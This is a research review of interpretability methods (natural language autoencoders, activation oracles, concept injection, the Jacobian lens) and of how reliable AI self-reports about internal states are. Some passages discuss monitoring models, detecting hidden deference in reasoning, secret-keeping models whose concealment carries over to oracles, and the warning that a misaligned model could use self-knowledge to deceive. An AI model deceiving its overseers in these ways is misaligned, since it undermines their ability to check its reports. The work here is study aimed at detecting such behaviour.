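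The researchers also compared these oracles with ones first trained to recover up to 50 tokens of text at a time. This training is simpler and needs less compute, and it often produced oracles that were about as good. But after two million or more training examples, in one test these oracles kept reproducing the text instead of answering the question. Rewording a question could also shift an oracle's score by ten percentage points in either direction, which makes small differences between the methods hard to interpret. The results so far support the idea that NLA training teaches a general skill in reading activations, but not that it is the most efficient way to teach it.

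### Cost

For Gemma-3-27B, which has 27 billion weights, reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The training took 1.5 days on two machines with eight Nvidia H100 AI processors each, or 576 processor-hours, not counting the warm start.

Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover longer transcripts in full. A verbalizer with 27 billion weights performs roughly two operations per weight for each token it writes, so it needs about 27 trillion operations to describe one activation. That is about 70 million times as many as Cunningham and colleagues estimate for linear probes on every layer of a model that size. Monitoring every token while a large model trains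 is therefore infeasible with NLAs, though it may be feasible with probes.

An NLA can write fewer descriptions by averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. With a window of 16 tokens, it writes a sixteenth as many. Bazzani and Mossing found that the best width depends on what one is looking for. Wider windows made secret words harder to recover, because descriptions mostly revealed the word at a single position, where the assistant's turn begins. Wider windows made facts invented by the target easier to detect, until the windows extended beyond the invented passage. Training the NLA partly on averaged activations improved its wide-window results on secret words and artificially added concepts.

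Researchers may also not need to train a new NLA for every version of a model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reused NLAs on lightly fine-tuned versions of the models those NLAs were trained on, and reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model.

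## What language models can report about their own internal states

An activation oracle or an NLA needs a second model, and someone has to pass activations to it. A chatbot can report on itself without this setup, but conversation alone can't show whether its explanation depends on its activations. Researchers have therefore changed a model's activations in a known way and checked whether its reports change accordingly, or trained models on facts about their own computations.

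### Concept injection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first posted in October 2025, tested Claude models with a method called *concept injection*. To get a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey records the activation just before the model answers "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average activation for the same request about other words. The next prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about. From just before this question until the end of the answer, Lindsey adds the vector to the activations at one layer:

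*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Here *v* is the vector for "bread" and α sets its strength. An answer counts as a success if it is coherent, claims to detect a thought, names the right concept, and makes the claim before mentioning the word. The last condition is needed because adding the vector makes the model more likely to write "bread", and the model could then infer the injection from its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. When Lindsey added no vector, none of the production models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. The vectors also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no". In another version, Lindsey invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The success rate was still 18%, so the model probably wasn't claiming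 detection just to bring up the concept.

Most trials failed, though. With the vector for "ocean", the model once denied having any injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without an explanation of the set-up, the model gave answers suggesting that it had detected the vector in 2 of 50 trials. A denial is therefore weak evidence that nothing was injected. If a model answers "yes" after 20% of injections and never otherwise, a "no" is still 80% as likely after an injection as without one.

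Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how a report can depend on the activations and still be wrong about the cause. Lindsey wrote the word "bread" into one of Opus 4.1's replies, where it made no sense. In its next turn, the model normally called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also added the "bread" vector to the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional, even though Lindsey had written it. The model evidently uses its earlier activations to judge whether it meant to write something.

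Lindsey sets four requirements for introspection. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. That dependence must not come through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, rather than only put the state into words. If someone stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love" and then asks what it is thinking about, it might begin with "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" without having registered anything about itself. Asking a yes/no question instead makes this explanation less likely, but Lindsey doesn't claim to have shown the fourth requirement directly.

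### Detecting a change without identifying it

Others can repeat the experiment on open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used 821 concepts and two of the largest open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar and colleagues, 2026) used 500 concepts and studied Gemma 3 27B most closely.

| Model | Claims to detect a thought | Claims detection and names the thought | False alarms |
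|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | n/a | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B without its refusal direction | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The rows differ in layers, strengths and scoring, so they can't be used to rank the models. The Qwen and Llama rows use the best layer for each column and exclude incoherent answers.

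The open models often detected something and then named the wrong concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Lederman and Mahowald found no relation between the wrong guesses and the right concepts, although there should be one if detection depended on the vector's content. They conclude that the models detect an anomaly and work out its content in some other way, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people work out the causes of their own behaviour.

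Two further experiments support this separation between detection and correct naming. In the first, the researchers replaced the model's previous reply, "Ok", with the injected word. This hint raised correct naming more than detection at every layer. At one layer of Qwen, correct naming rose from 6.1% to 23.8%, while the largest rise in detection at any layer was 11.4 percentage points. In the second, they stopped adding the vector before Qwen began its answer, and correct naming dropped sharply while detection did not. *Latent Introspection* (2026) also studies injections that end before the answer, and reports that models can detect a concept that researchers injected into an earlier message.

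Some of the detections probably come from a tendency to answer "yes" to strange questions. With vectors added at one layer, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. In 16.3% of coherent answers, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it reported an injection into another model as often as one into itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore focus on layers where this rarely happened. At those layers, Qwen reported its own injections more often than it agreed to any of the false claims.

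Macar and colleagues traced how Gemma detects an injected concept vector. Some features promote the answer "No" by default. The injected vector activates other features in the layers just after the injection, which suppress the first group and make "Yes" more likely. The model uses largely different components, in later layers, to name the concept. A single direction that makes the model say "yes" can't fully explain the results. For 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, both adding and subtracting the difference between their vectors triggered detection. If one direction were responsible, at most one of the two would have done so.

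A model's ability to detect its own thoughts depends on training after the initial text prediction. Before that training, Gemma reported detecting a thought in 42.3% of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. In another model, OLMo, the ability appeared only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Some of this later training also seems to hide the ability. Chat models learn to deny having thoughts, and removing the internal direction Gemma uses for refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%. A low detection rate may therefore partly reflect what a model has learned to say about itself.

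*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) questions whether these models specifically detect changes to their activations. In Lindsey's trials, an altered activation is always an unusual one, so a model that responds to anything unusual would score just as well. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which the activations are unaltered but the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the models were asked whether the prompt, the activations or neither had been altered, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose "neither".

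Singh and colleagues' result fits the mechanism in Gemma, since a general anomaly detector would need features that respond to changes in many directions. But they could not test the Claude models, and they don't conclude that the models they did test lack introspection. They point out that a simple rule, such as printing "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeds a certain size, could detect injections reliably. On present evidence, a "yes" from one of these models is a sign that something unusual is happening, but the concept it names needs separate confirmation.

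### Training a model on its own computations

Concept injection tests what a model can report without special training. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to give three kinds of explanation of their internal activity, using the results of interpretability experiments as the correct answers.

- **Feature descriptions.** The model receives a direction from one of the target's layers and describes the text that activates it. The training answers are existing labels of sparse autoencoder features.
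- **Changed activations.** The researchers run the target on "Paris is the capital of" and replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The model predicts whether the target's answer changes, and to what.
- **Removed input.** The target answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint such as "Hint: B". The model predicts whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what.

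In each case the target model stays fixed and a fine-tuned copy explains it. Li, Guo and colleagues admit that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense, because the copy's behaviour changes as it learns. They mainly asked whether the copy explains the target better than other models with the same training do, which is the test for privileged access.

The next table gives results for feature descriptions, with Llama 3.1 8B as the target. The first score compares the description with the existing label. The second measures how well the description predicts where the direction is active, using whole activations, which the models had not trained on. The maximum for both is 100.

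| Source of the description | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (copy of the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without training, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The copy of the target model did better than a model almost nine times its size, but Llama 3 8B, an older relative with the same training, did as well as the copy. Li, Guo and colleagues attribute the advantage to similar activations. A reporter with a different internal format first has to learn a translation, and the 70-billion-parameter model scored only 12.6 on whole activations when the researchers didn't train that translation beforehand. The result is good evidence that a reporter should resemble its target, but weaker evidence of privileged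 access in the strict sense, because the reporter didn't have to be the same model as the target.

Because of this similarity, the copy also needs less training data, which matters because these labels are expensive to produce. With 0.8% of the training features, the copy reached 71% of its final score on features, while Qwen reached 35% of its own, lower final score.

The target model in the other two tasks was Qwen3-8B. A trained copy of it predicted the effect of changed activations exactly in 64.0% of cases, and a trained Llama 3.1 8B did so in 54.1%. The difference was larger for the effect of removing hints, which the Qwen copy predicted correctly in 83.4% of cases and Llama in 58.1%. Without this training, Qwen scored 5.0% on changed activations and 8.9% on removed hints, and it almost never predicted that removing a hint would change the answer.

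The hint task comes closest to testing what the patient in the medical example wants to know, which is whether the diagnosis would be the same without the patient's guess. Training made a very large difference on this task. But the copy could succeed without inspecting any record of the original decision. It could work out how it would answer the question without the hint, and it would usually be right because it is nearly the same model as the target. Singh and colleagues make this point about an earlier experiment in which models predicted their own behaviour. Such a prediction can be accurate and useful, and another model may be unable to match it, but it comes from a new run of the computation.

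Tests of privileged access are also easy to get wrong. In an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B read sentences about everyday actions, some of them unethical, and the researchers split the sentences into two groups based on the model's activations. They then showed the model some labeled sentences and asked it to label new ones. Its accuracy was well above chance, which seemed to show that it could monitor its activations. But Singh and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the labels from the token embeddings alone, before the model had computed anything from them, and the probes did as well as the model or better. When the groups were instead defined by an arbitrary direction unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the larger group. The model had probably learned the groups from the sentences rather than by monitoring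 its activations.

### The case for introspection over outside explainers

Belinda Li makes the wider argument for this kind of training in *Introspective Interpretability*, where she gives a three-part definition of introspection. The post's date is February 2024 in its header but February 2026 in its citation entry, and it discusses papers from late 2025.

The model must be *self-consistent*, meaning that its reports about itself match its behaviour or internal mechanisms. The match must be *causal*, so a change to one should change the other. If developers train the medical model to defer less to patients, its description of itself should change accordingly. If they train it to report that patients' guesses don't affect its answers, the guesses should stop affecting its answers. The model must also have *privileged access* to information about itself that an outside model lacks, even if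 the outside model sees all its inputs and outputs. These three requirements roughly correspond to Lindsey's first three. Li leaves out Lindsey's fourth, that a model must represent its own state, because such a representation has no obvious practical benefit for interpretability.

She argues against outside explainers partly because a model that explains itself needs less data. An outside model receives only the activations it is given and has to learn to interpret them, whereas the model itself can reuse the mechanisms it already has. It might also combine several skills to answer a kind of question that nobody trained it on. Outside explainers also have a practical drawback, because users might get one reason from the chatbot and a different one from the tool that monitors it. A model that explains itself can answer follow-up questions in the same conversation, and training it to keep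 its behaviour in line with its explanations may make it more predictable.

Li writes that introspective methods outperform outside ones by definition, because a model that does worse than an outside method doesn't count as introspective. In practice, models have so far outperformed outside methods on a few narrow tasks. When researchers train a model to explain itself, each update can change the behaviour that the labels describe, so they may have to keep producing new labels. Many explanations are also easy to guess, so training on them needn't teach a model to examine itself. For example, anyone can predict that "Paris" matters more than "the" in "Paris is the capital of".

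Developers may also have reasons to prefer explanations that come from outside the model. Li, Guo and colleagues warn that better self-reports could lead people to trust models too much, and that a misaligned model might use self-knowledge to deceive. In high-stakes cases, they want people to check self-reports by using methods that work directly on the model's internals or by rerunning the model with a changed input.

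### The Jacobian lens

Neither concept injection nor this training shows which parts of its activity a model can put into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for those parts in Claude models. They drew on global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness that describes the brain as many specialised systems working separately and mostly without awareness. According to the theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that the other systems can read.

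Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how an activation affects what the model might say now or later. Imagine changing one number in the activation at layer *l* very slightly and recording how much each number in the final layer's activation changes, at the same token and at every later one. Doing this for all the numbers gives a table of rates of change, called a Jacobian matrix. Gurnee and colleagues average these tables over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

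*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final layer, token *t*′) / ∂*h*(layer *l*, token *t*), for all *t*′ ≥ *t*

The lens multiplies an activation by this average and then applies the model's usual output step:

*p*ₗ = softmax(*U* · norm(*J*ₗ*h*ₗ))

Without *J*ₗ, this is the logit lens. Suppose activations have only two numbers, and the output step scores "reflux" by the first and "angina" by the second. Suppose also that the later layers, on average, swap the two. For an activation of (3, 1), the logit lens ranks "reflux" first. The Jacobian lens multiplies by *J*ₗ, gets (1, 3) and ranks "angina" first, which is the word this activation promotes. The averaging is meant to separate what the model could output in many contexts from what it happens to output in one.

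In the middle layers, the lens often shows words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider". When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the activations, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

### The J-space

The lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction at every layer. An activation can then be written as

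*h* = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₖ*v*ₖ + *r*

where the *v*s are the directions of a few tokens, the *a*s are amounts that can't be negative, and *r* is the rest. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of all such sums, usually with at most 25 directions, the *J-space*. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in activations. It also carries surprisingly little of any one concept. When they made concept vectors in the same way as Lindsey, a median of only 6–7% of a vector's variance lay in the J-space.

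The small J-space part of a concept vector has most of the influence on what the model reports. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 silently chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered. The researchers swapped the item's direction for another's, such as rugby's, and checked whether the new item entered the model's five most probable answers. It did in 88% of trials when they used the lens directions, and in 59% when they used the J-space part of the concept vectors. When they used the other 93% or so of the vectors, scaled to the same strength, it did in 5%. That effect disappeared when the researchers kept the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

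The J-space may also explain some of the wrong guesses in concept injection. Gurnee and colleagues began the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought, so the model only had to name the thought. When nothing was injected, its most likely word was "elephant", which the lens had already shown while the model was reading the question. When they injected "lightning" during that reading, the model named lightning. A model that has to name a thought apparently reports whatever is in the J-space at the time, injected or not. Because the researchers supplied the claim of detection, their success rates can't be compared with Lindsey's.

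### Reporting French while writing Spanish

The most informative experiment on self-reports used eight short passages in various languages, and no passage named the language it was written in. For a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped the lens directions for "Spanish" and "French" while the model processed the question.

| Task | Normal answer | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
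| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway through (it does) | Yes | Yes |

Across all eight passages, the answers to the first three kinds of question followed the exchange on nearly every trial, while the answers to the last two hardly changed. The model needs information about the language to continue the passage, but it doesn't get it from the part of its activity that it uses to name the language.

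The continuation might have relied on the unaltered activations of the passage, because the researchers made the exchange only on the tokens of the question. A second experiment partly answers this objection. Claude read text with lines of roughly equal length. It could report the length of a line, and when it continued the text, it broke its own lines at about the right place. The researchers then made an exchange at every token, replacing every number in the forties with one in the sixties. The reported length changed from 46 to 65, but the line breaks stayed where they were. During the continuation, the lens showed no numbers.

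A model can therefore report on one part of its processing while another part produces the output. After the exchange, "French" accurately describes what the J-space holds, even though the model is still writing in Spanish. The same could happen in the medical model. Its J-space might hold "burning after meals", which the model would then give as its reason, while the patient's guess affects the diagnosis by another route. The experiments don't show how often this happens when nobody alters the activations. In the unaltered language example, the report and the continuation are both Spanish. But *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) cites earlier work in which a model's description of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had done so.

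Like the logit lens, the Jacobian lens can show a word that the output doesn't depend on. It showed "Spanish" about equally often in all the tasks, including those where exchanging the word didn't change the output.

Some outputs depend on the J-space. On questions that need an unstated intermediate step, like the one about the spider, replacing that step with another changed Sonnet 4.5's top answer to match in 70% of cases. When the researchers removed the strongest J-space contents, Claude still wrote fluently, classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to near zero. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less if it could write out its steps. Self-reports may therefore be more reliable for deliberate reasoning than for practised skills, though nobody has tested this directly.

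### Objections to the workspace interpretation

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory for the brain, call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research but see several differences from the human workspace. Anthropic invited their commentary, and some of the paper's analyses came out of their exchanges with Lindsey.

In people, a stimulus enters the workspace suddenly and completely or not at all, which Dehaene and Naccache call ignition. They concluded that ignition had not yet been fully demonstrated in Claude. Later analyses provided partial evidence for it by showing that the middle layers settle on one reading of an ambiguous word. The J-space also seemed too large, with about 25 active directions compared with three or four items in human working memory. However, many of those directions belong to one idea, and when the model read lists of unrelated words,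 only about six were present at a time. The brain also sustains its workspace through loops of activity, whereas a transformer passes information forward through its layers and loops only by reading its own output. Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations, so Dehaene and Naccache doubt that it has a continuous sense of self.

Gurnee and colleagues treat self-monitoring as a separate requirement for consciousness and consider the evidence for it preliminary. In one test, Claude had to copy a sentence without thinking about a certain concept. The concept usually appeared in the J-space anyway, and "damn" appeared in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the same model before it was trained as an assistant. The word might be a reaction to the failure, but Gurnee and colleagues concede that the instruction alone could have produced it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language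 models* (2026) leaves open whether Claude feels anything at all.

One technical objection is that the lens selects directions by their effect on the model's words, so changing those directions would be expected to change its reports. The results on reasoning are stronger evidence because nothing in the lens's construction guarantees them. Singh and colleagues' criticism of other intervention experiments also applies here. Changing the answer by changing a representation shows that the representation affects the answer, but it doesn't show that the model has represented anything about its own state. Replacing "Soccer" with "Rugby" may work in the same way as Lindsey's imagined model that outputs "love".

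The lens gives only single tokens, so it shows "prompt" and "injection" separately, and it might show "guess", "burning" and "reflux" without indicating which led to which. Some of its readings make no sense, and it finds little in the first third of the layers, possibly because it works poorly there. Gurnee and colleagues also can't predict whether a new task will use the J-space.

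## How much of a report comes from the activations

A reporter can read an answer from what the target represents, or it can recover the input text and work out the answer from its own knowledge. Both methods can give the same answer. To tell them apart, researchers remove one of the reporter's sources of information and check whether its answers get worse.

### A model that receives only the text

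Li and colleagues repeated Pan and colleagues' test on facts about a person or thing the target had just read about. As a control, they added an ordinary copy of the same model that received the original text and the question but no activations. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over six kinds of fact.

| Method | What it receives | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
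| Pan and colleagues' reporter | Activations of all tokens | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | One activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary copy of the model | The text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The trained reporter must have used the activations to identify the person or thing the question was about, but it needed nothing else from the target. These questions can therefore test whether the activations still contain the input, but not whether the target has added anything to it.

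Li and colleagues then checked whether text inversion could explain the reporter's scores. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million short passages to reconstruct a text from its layer-15 activations, and gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama. This procedure uses the activations only through the reconstructed text, yet its accuracy also averaged 0.64. It matched or beat the trained reporter on four kinds of fact and did worse on the two about athletes. With only one activation, the reconstructions were poorer, and the procedure matched Patchscopes on about half of the tasks.

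Text inversion is therefore enough to explain most of the reporter's success on this test. That doesn't prove the reporter works this way. The reconstructed text might also contain some information the target added, though Li and colleagues think this unlikely because they trained the inversion model to reproduce the input exactly.

### When the reporter and the target know different facts

A better test is to ask the reporter for facts that only the target has learned. Li and colleagues invented people with a home country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They fine-tuned the target on biographies of these people and interviews with them, but didn't show any of this to the reporter. The next table gives the accuracy for home country, with Llama as the target.

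| Version | Text only | Trained reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the person's name | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Attributes shuffled among the people | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Invented names and invented attributes | 0.00 | 0.00 |

An accuracy of 72% is not strong evidence that the reporter can read the target's knowledge, because a name in that version is a good clue to the country, and the score fell almost to zero when shuffling removed the clue. Reporters that received activations from the "shuffled" target even gave the original attributes more often than the ones the target had learned, so their answers were evidently based on the names. In the version with invented names and attributes, the reporter scored zero on all six attributes, although Li and colleagues had confirmed that the target had learned the answers.

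They also reversed the set-up by teaching the invented facts to the reporter and not to the target. The target had never encountered these facts, but the trained reporter still described them, giving the "right" answer in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers may have been right by chance, since each attribute had at most ten possible values.

These experiments used 8-billion-weight models and a reporter trained on one narrow set of questions, so they don't show that a reporter can't read a target's own knowledge. With more varied training, the oracles of Karvonen and colleagues scored above zero in tests with similar fictional people. Their oracles also named secret words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the target's fine-tuning data, which text inversion can't explain.

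*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports a much higher success rate on a similar secret-word game. An oracle trained on the original model's activations named the exact word in 93% of cases where the fine-tuned model was giving hints. The hints narrow down the word, so the oracle could have guessed it in some cases from recovered text. Recovery remained strong when the model had to produce controlled or uninformative text, which is stronger evidence that the oracle wasn't just guessing from text. But a forum post on the same project, with the same title, reports that an oracle built on the secret-keeping model rarely recovered that model's word. The oracle may have inherited the model's tendency not to say it.

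A report's content therefore depends heavily on the reporter's own weights. Li and colleagues' results suggest that the reporter should share the target's knowledge, but a reporter fine-tuned from the target may also share any training that made the target conceal something.

### A trial of activation oracles on safety tasks

Activation oracles have succeeded mostly on models with planted secrets. Jakkli and colleagues (2026) tried the released Qwen3 oracles on more realistic problems in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*. A longer forum version, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, gives the details.

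The researchers asked the oracle 77 questions about 33 pieces of reasoning in subjects such as geometry, physics and logic, and a language model judged 49.4% of the answers vague or generic. The oracle often answered that the target was uncertain about its calculations, which would fit almost any mathematics problem. More specific answers often contained invented details. When the target was counting the ways to arrange plates in a circle, the oracle answered that the target was considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". For a problem about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle mentioned eggs laid by two hens.

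Jakkli and colleagues designed three tasks in which recovering nearby text doesn't help.

- **Predicting a number.** The target had to answer an arithmetic problem without writing any steps, and the oracle had to name the answer from the activations just before it. The oracle kept producing "10" and "12", whether the answer was 138 or −8,369. The researchers didn't check whether the right number was among the oracle's next most probable answers.
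- **Detecting deference to the user.** A stated preference had changed the target's answer, and the target's written reasoning defended the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle had to tell ten such transcripts from ten without the preference. Its AUROC was 0.60 at best, not much better than guessing. A probe reached 0.77, but on the same examples that it had trained on, so this figure is probably too high. With so few transcripts, neither number is precise.
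- **Noticing missing information.** The target worked on a problem that was either complete or lacked a key fact, and the oracle received activations from neutral words such as "That means we only need to". The words were identical in both cases. The oracle answered that information was missing 59% of the time when the problem was complete and 57% of the time when it wasn't. It gave the same answer for both in 53 of 54 pairs, and never correctly identified what was missing.

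Another possible explanation for the last result is that the activations at those neutral words don't encode that a fact is missing, in which case no reporter could succeed.

The oracle did slightly better at explaining why the target was about to turn back in its reasoning, for example by writing "Wait". About 10% of its answers at 2,300 such points were correct and specific. About 5% remained after the researchers removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text. They then edited the reasoning so that the target turned back for a different reason, but kept the words at the point of reading the same. The oracle's answer changed correctly in 8 of 15 cases, but each time it only repeated a keyword from just before that point. In one case, the target had been checking that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and the edit made it check the last digit instead. The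 oracle's answer changed from algebraic identities to the last digit, but the words "units digit" appeared right before the activations it received.

An oracle can also answer without using the activations. Some Chinese models withhold facts about politically sensitive events, and the researchers asked the oracle whether the target was withholding information. When their results for three topics are added together, the oracle detected censorship in 5 of 9 answers with activations and in 7 of 9 without them. An ordinary copy of Qwen, given the transcript, detected it in 5 of 9. The oracle is a fine-tuned Qwen model, so it already contained the facts, and fine-tuning seems to have weakened its censorship.

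The trial also produced some positive results. The oracle chose correctly among four possible reasons for turning back on 66% of 15 questions, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the words at that point. It was also better than a text-only model at predicting the words before and after a given point. Its most impressive result was detecting a weak "pirate" vector that the researchers had added to the target's activations. The oracle's answers mentioned the sea and adventure while the target's text still looked normal. This result may help explain the earlier successes, because narrow fine-tuning can shift a model's activations in a constant direction, much as an added vector does. A planted secret may therefore be unusually easy to read. Karvonen and colleagues tried to prevent this by making ordinary chat 90% of the fine-tuning data for their secret-word models.

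Jakkli and colleagues call the trial a "meaningful negative update" on the released oracles, but they concede that they may have evaluated them wrongly or used them for the wrong things. They blame the training data more than the basic idea, and they recommend that future evaluations include a run without activations and tasks that text inversion can't solve. Bauer and colleagues designed their oracle's training data partly in response. The oracle's modest gains support the view that better data helps, but the new oracles are still far from reliable on questions of this kind.

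### False statements in NLA descriptions

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) have passed one version of the text-only control. In tests by Bazzani and Mossing, Qwen3-8B gave better answers with an NLA's descriptions than with the text. This is good evidence that the descriptions contain more than the model can state when it reads the same text, but not that the text lacks that information.

NLA descriptions also contain many plainly false statements. To find out which ones to trust, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each description into claims and checked them against the text. Claims about the theme of the text were true more often than claims about names or details. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) give the rates as 64% for themes, 28% for named people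 or things, and 24% for details. The false claims were usually related to the text. For example, for a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a real Korean chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

Repetition is another useful sign. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the last ten tokens of each text separately and found that claims appearing at several of them were more likely to be true. But the descriptions aren't independent, since neighbouring activations have a lot in common and could produce the same mistake.

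The reconstructor provides some evidence too. On average, deleting a true claim from a description worsened the rebuilt activation more than deleting a false one did. Deleting a false claim related to the text also worsened it more than deleting an unrelated false claim. But the differences were noisy within a single transcript, so this check can't settle whether a particular claim is true.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how common the problem is in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A language model split each description into assertions and compared them with the source text. The source contradicted or didn't support 76.3% of the assertions from the best NLA and 92.6% of those from the worst. These assertions made up more than half of the words in the descriptions.

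The same descriptions were still informative. Another judge, which saw only the description, correctly identified properties of the source text such as its topic, tense or language 79% to 86% of the time. It picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. One source gave the real name of the singer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description called him Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. A reader can still tell that the text is about somebody's real name, even though all the names are wrong. Šekrst and Geld had objected that a text can identify an activation without describing it truly, and these results show how inaccurate such a text can be.

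Lek and colleagues also checked that the descriptions gave useful information beyond the topic. They paired each source with a very similar one that had a different answer to some question, as with "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They compared how probable the right answer was given the correct description with how probable it was given the similar text's description. Before reinforcement learning, the right answer was typically two to three times as probable with the correct description. Within a few hundred training steps, it was three to eleven times as probable. Most of this change came from the similar text's description becoming more misleading, but the correct description also became more helpful.

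### Whether training makes the problem worse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning, but it rose in later experiments on smaller models. When Lek and colleagues repeated the standard training on three open models, the share of unsupported assertions grew by up to 11 percentage points as reconstruction improved. Zhang and Turner trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and saw the share of claims that were true of the text, which they call "plausible", fall from 21% to 7.6%.

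Several differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement. The Claude models are much more capable, and each group used its own judge and its own rules for counting claims. Zhang and Turner also trained on a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's standard recipe for that model uses. Still, none of the three groups found that standard training made descriptions more truthful, though one might have expected it to, given the result that true claims help reconstruction more.

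### Why the reward permits false statements

Training doesn't penalize the verbalizer for a false statement that the reconstructor ignores, though the statement takes up space in the report. A false statement can even increase the verbalizer's reward if it helps the reconstructor produce the right activation.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) measured how often the reconstructor ignores a claim by changing 1,517 specific claims in a released NLA's descriptions, one at a time, to false alternatives. The reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the same kind of test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing a description hardly affected the reconstruction, but masking its content words ruined it. The reconstructor evidently relies on the general meaning and makes little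 use of specific details.

The specific details may not be in the activation. Dingeto's probes were about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general topic. If the activation encodes "Korean history" but not which king the text mentions, any king the verbalizer names must come from its own training.

To test how few true statements an NLA needs, Zhang and Turner asked Claude to write false statements about each text for the warm start, then continued with the standard training. The resulting NLA explained 68% of the variance in the activations, compared with 70% for an NLA with an ordinary warm start, although only 0.7% of its claims were plausible. One likely reason is that Claude usually quoted the final words of the text correctly even when told to write only falsehoods. An NLA that started from just the last paragraph of Claude's ordinary summaries, which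 deals with the final token, reached 67%. The falsehoods may also have varied with the text in a pattern the reconstructor could learn.

Training removes some of what the warm start puts in. When Zhang and Turner added to every summary a sentence about the need to destroy Carthage, the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps. A sentence that never changes can't help distinguish one activation from another, and it takes up space in a description of limited length. A false statement that changes with the text is more likely to survive, because it can help distinguish activations.

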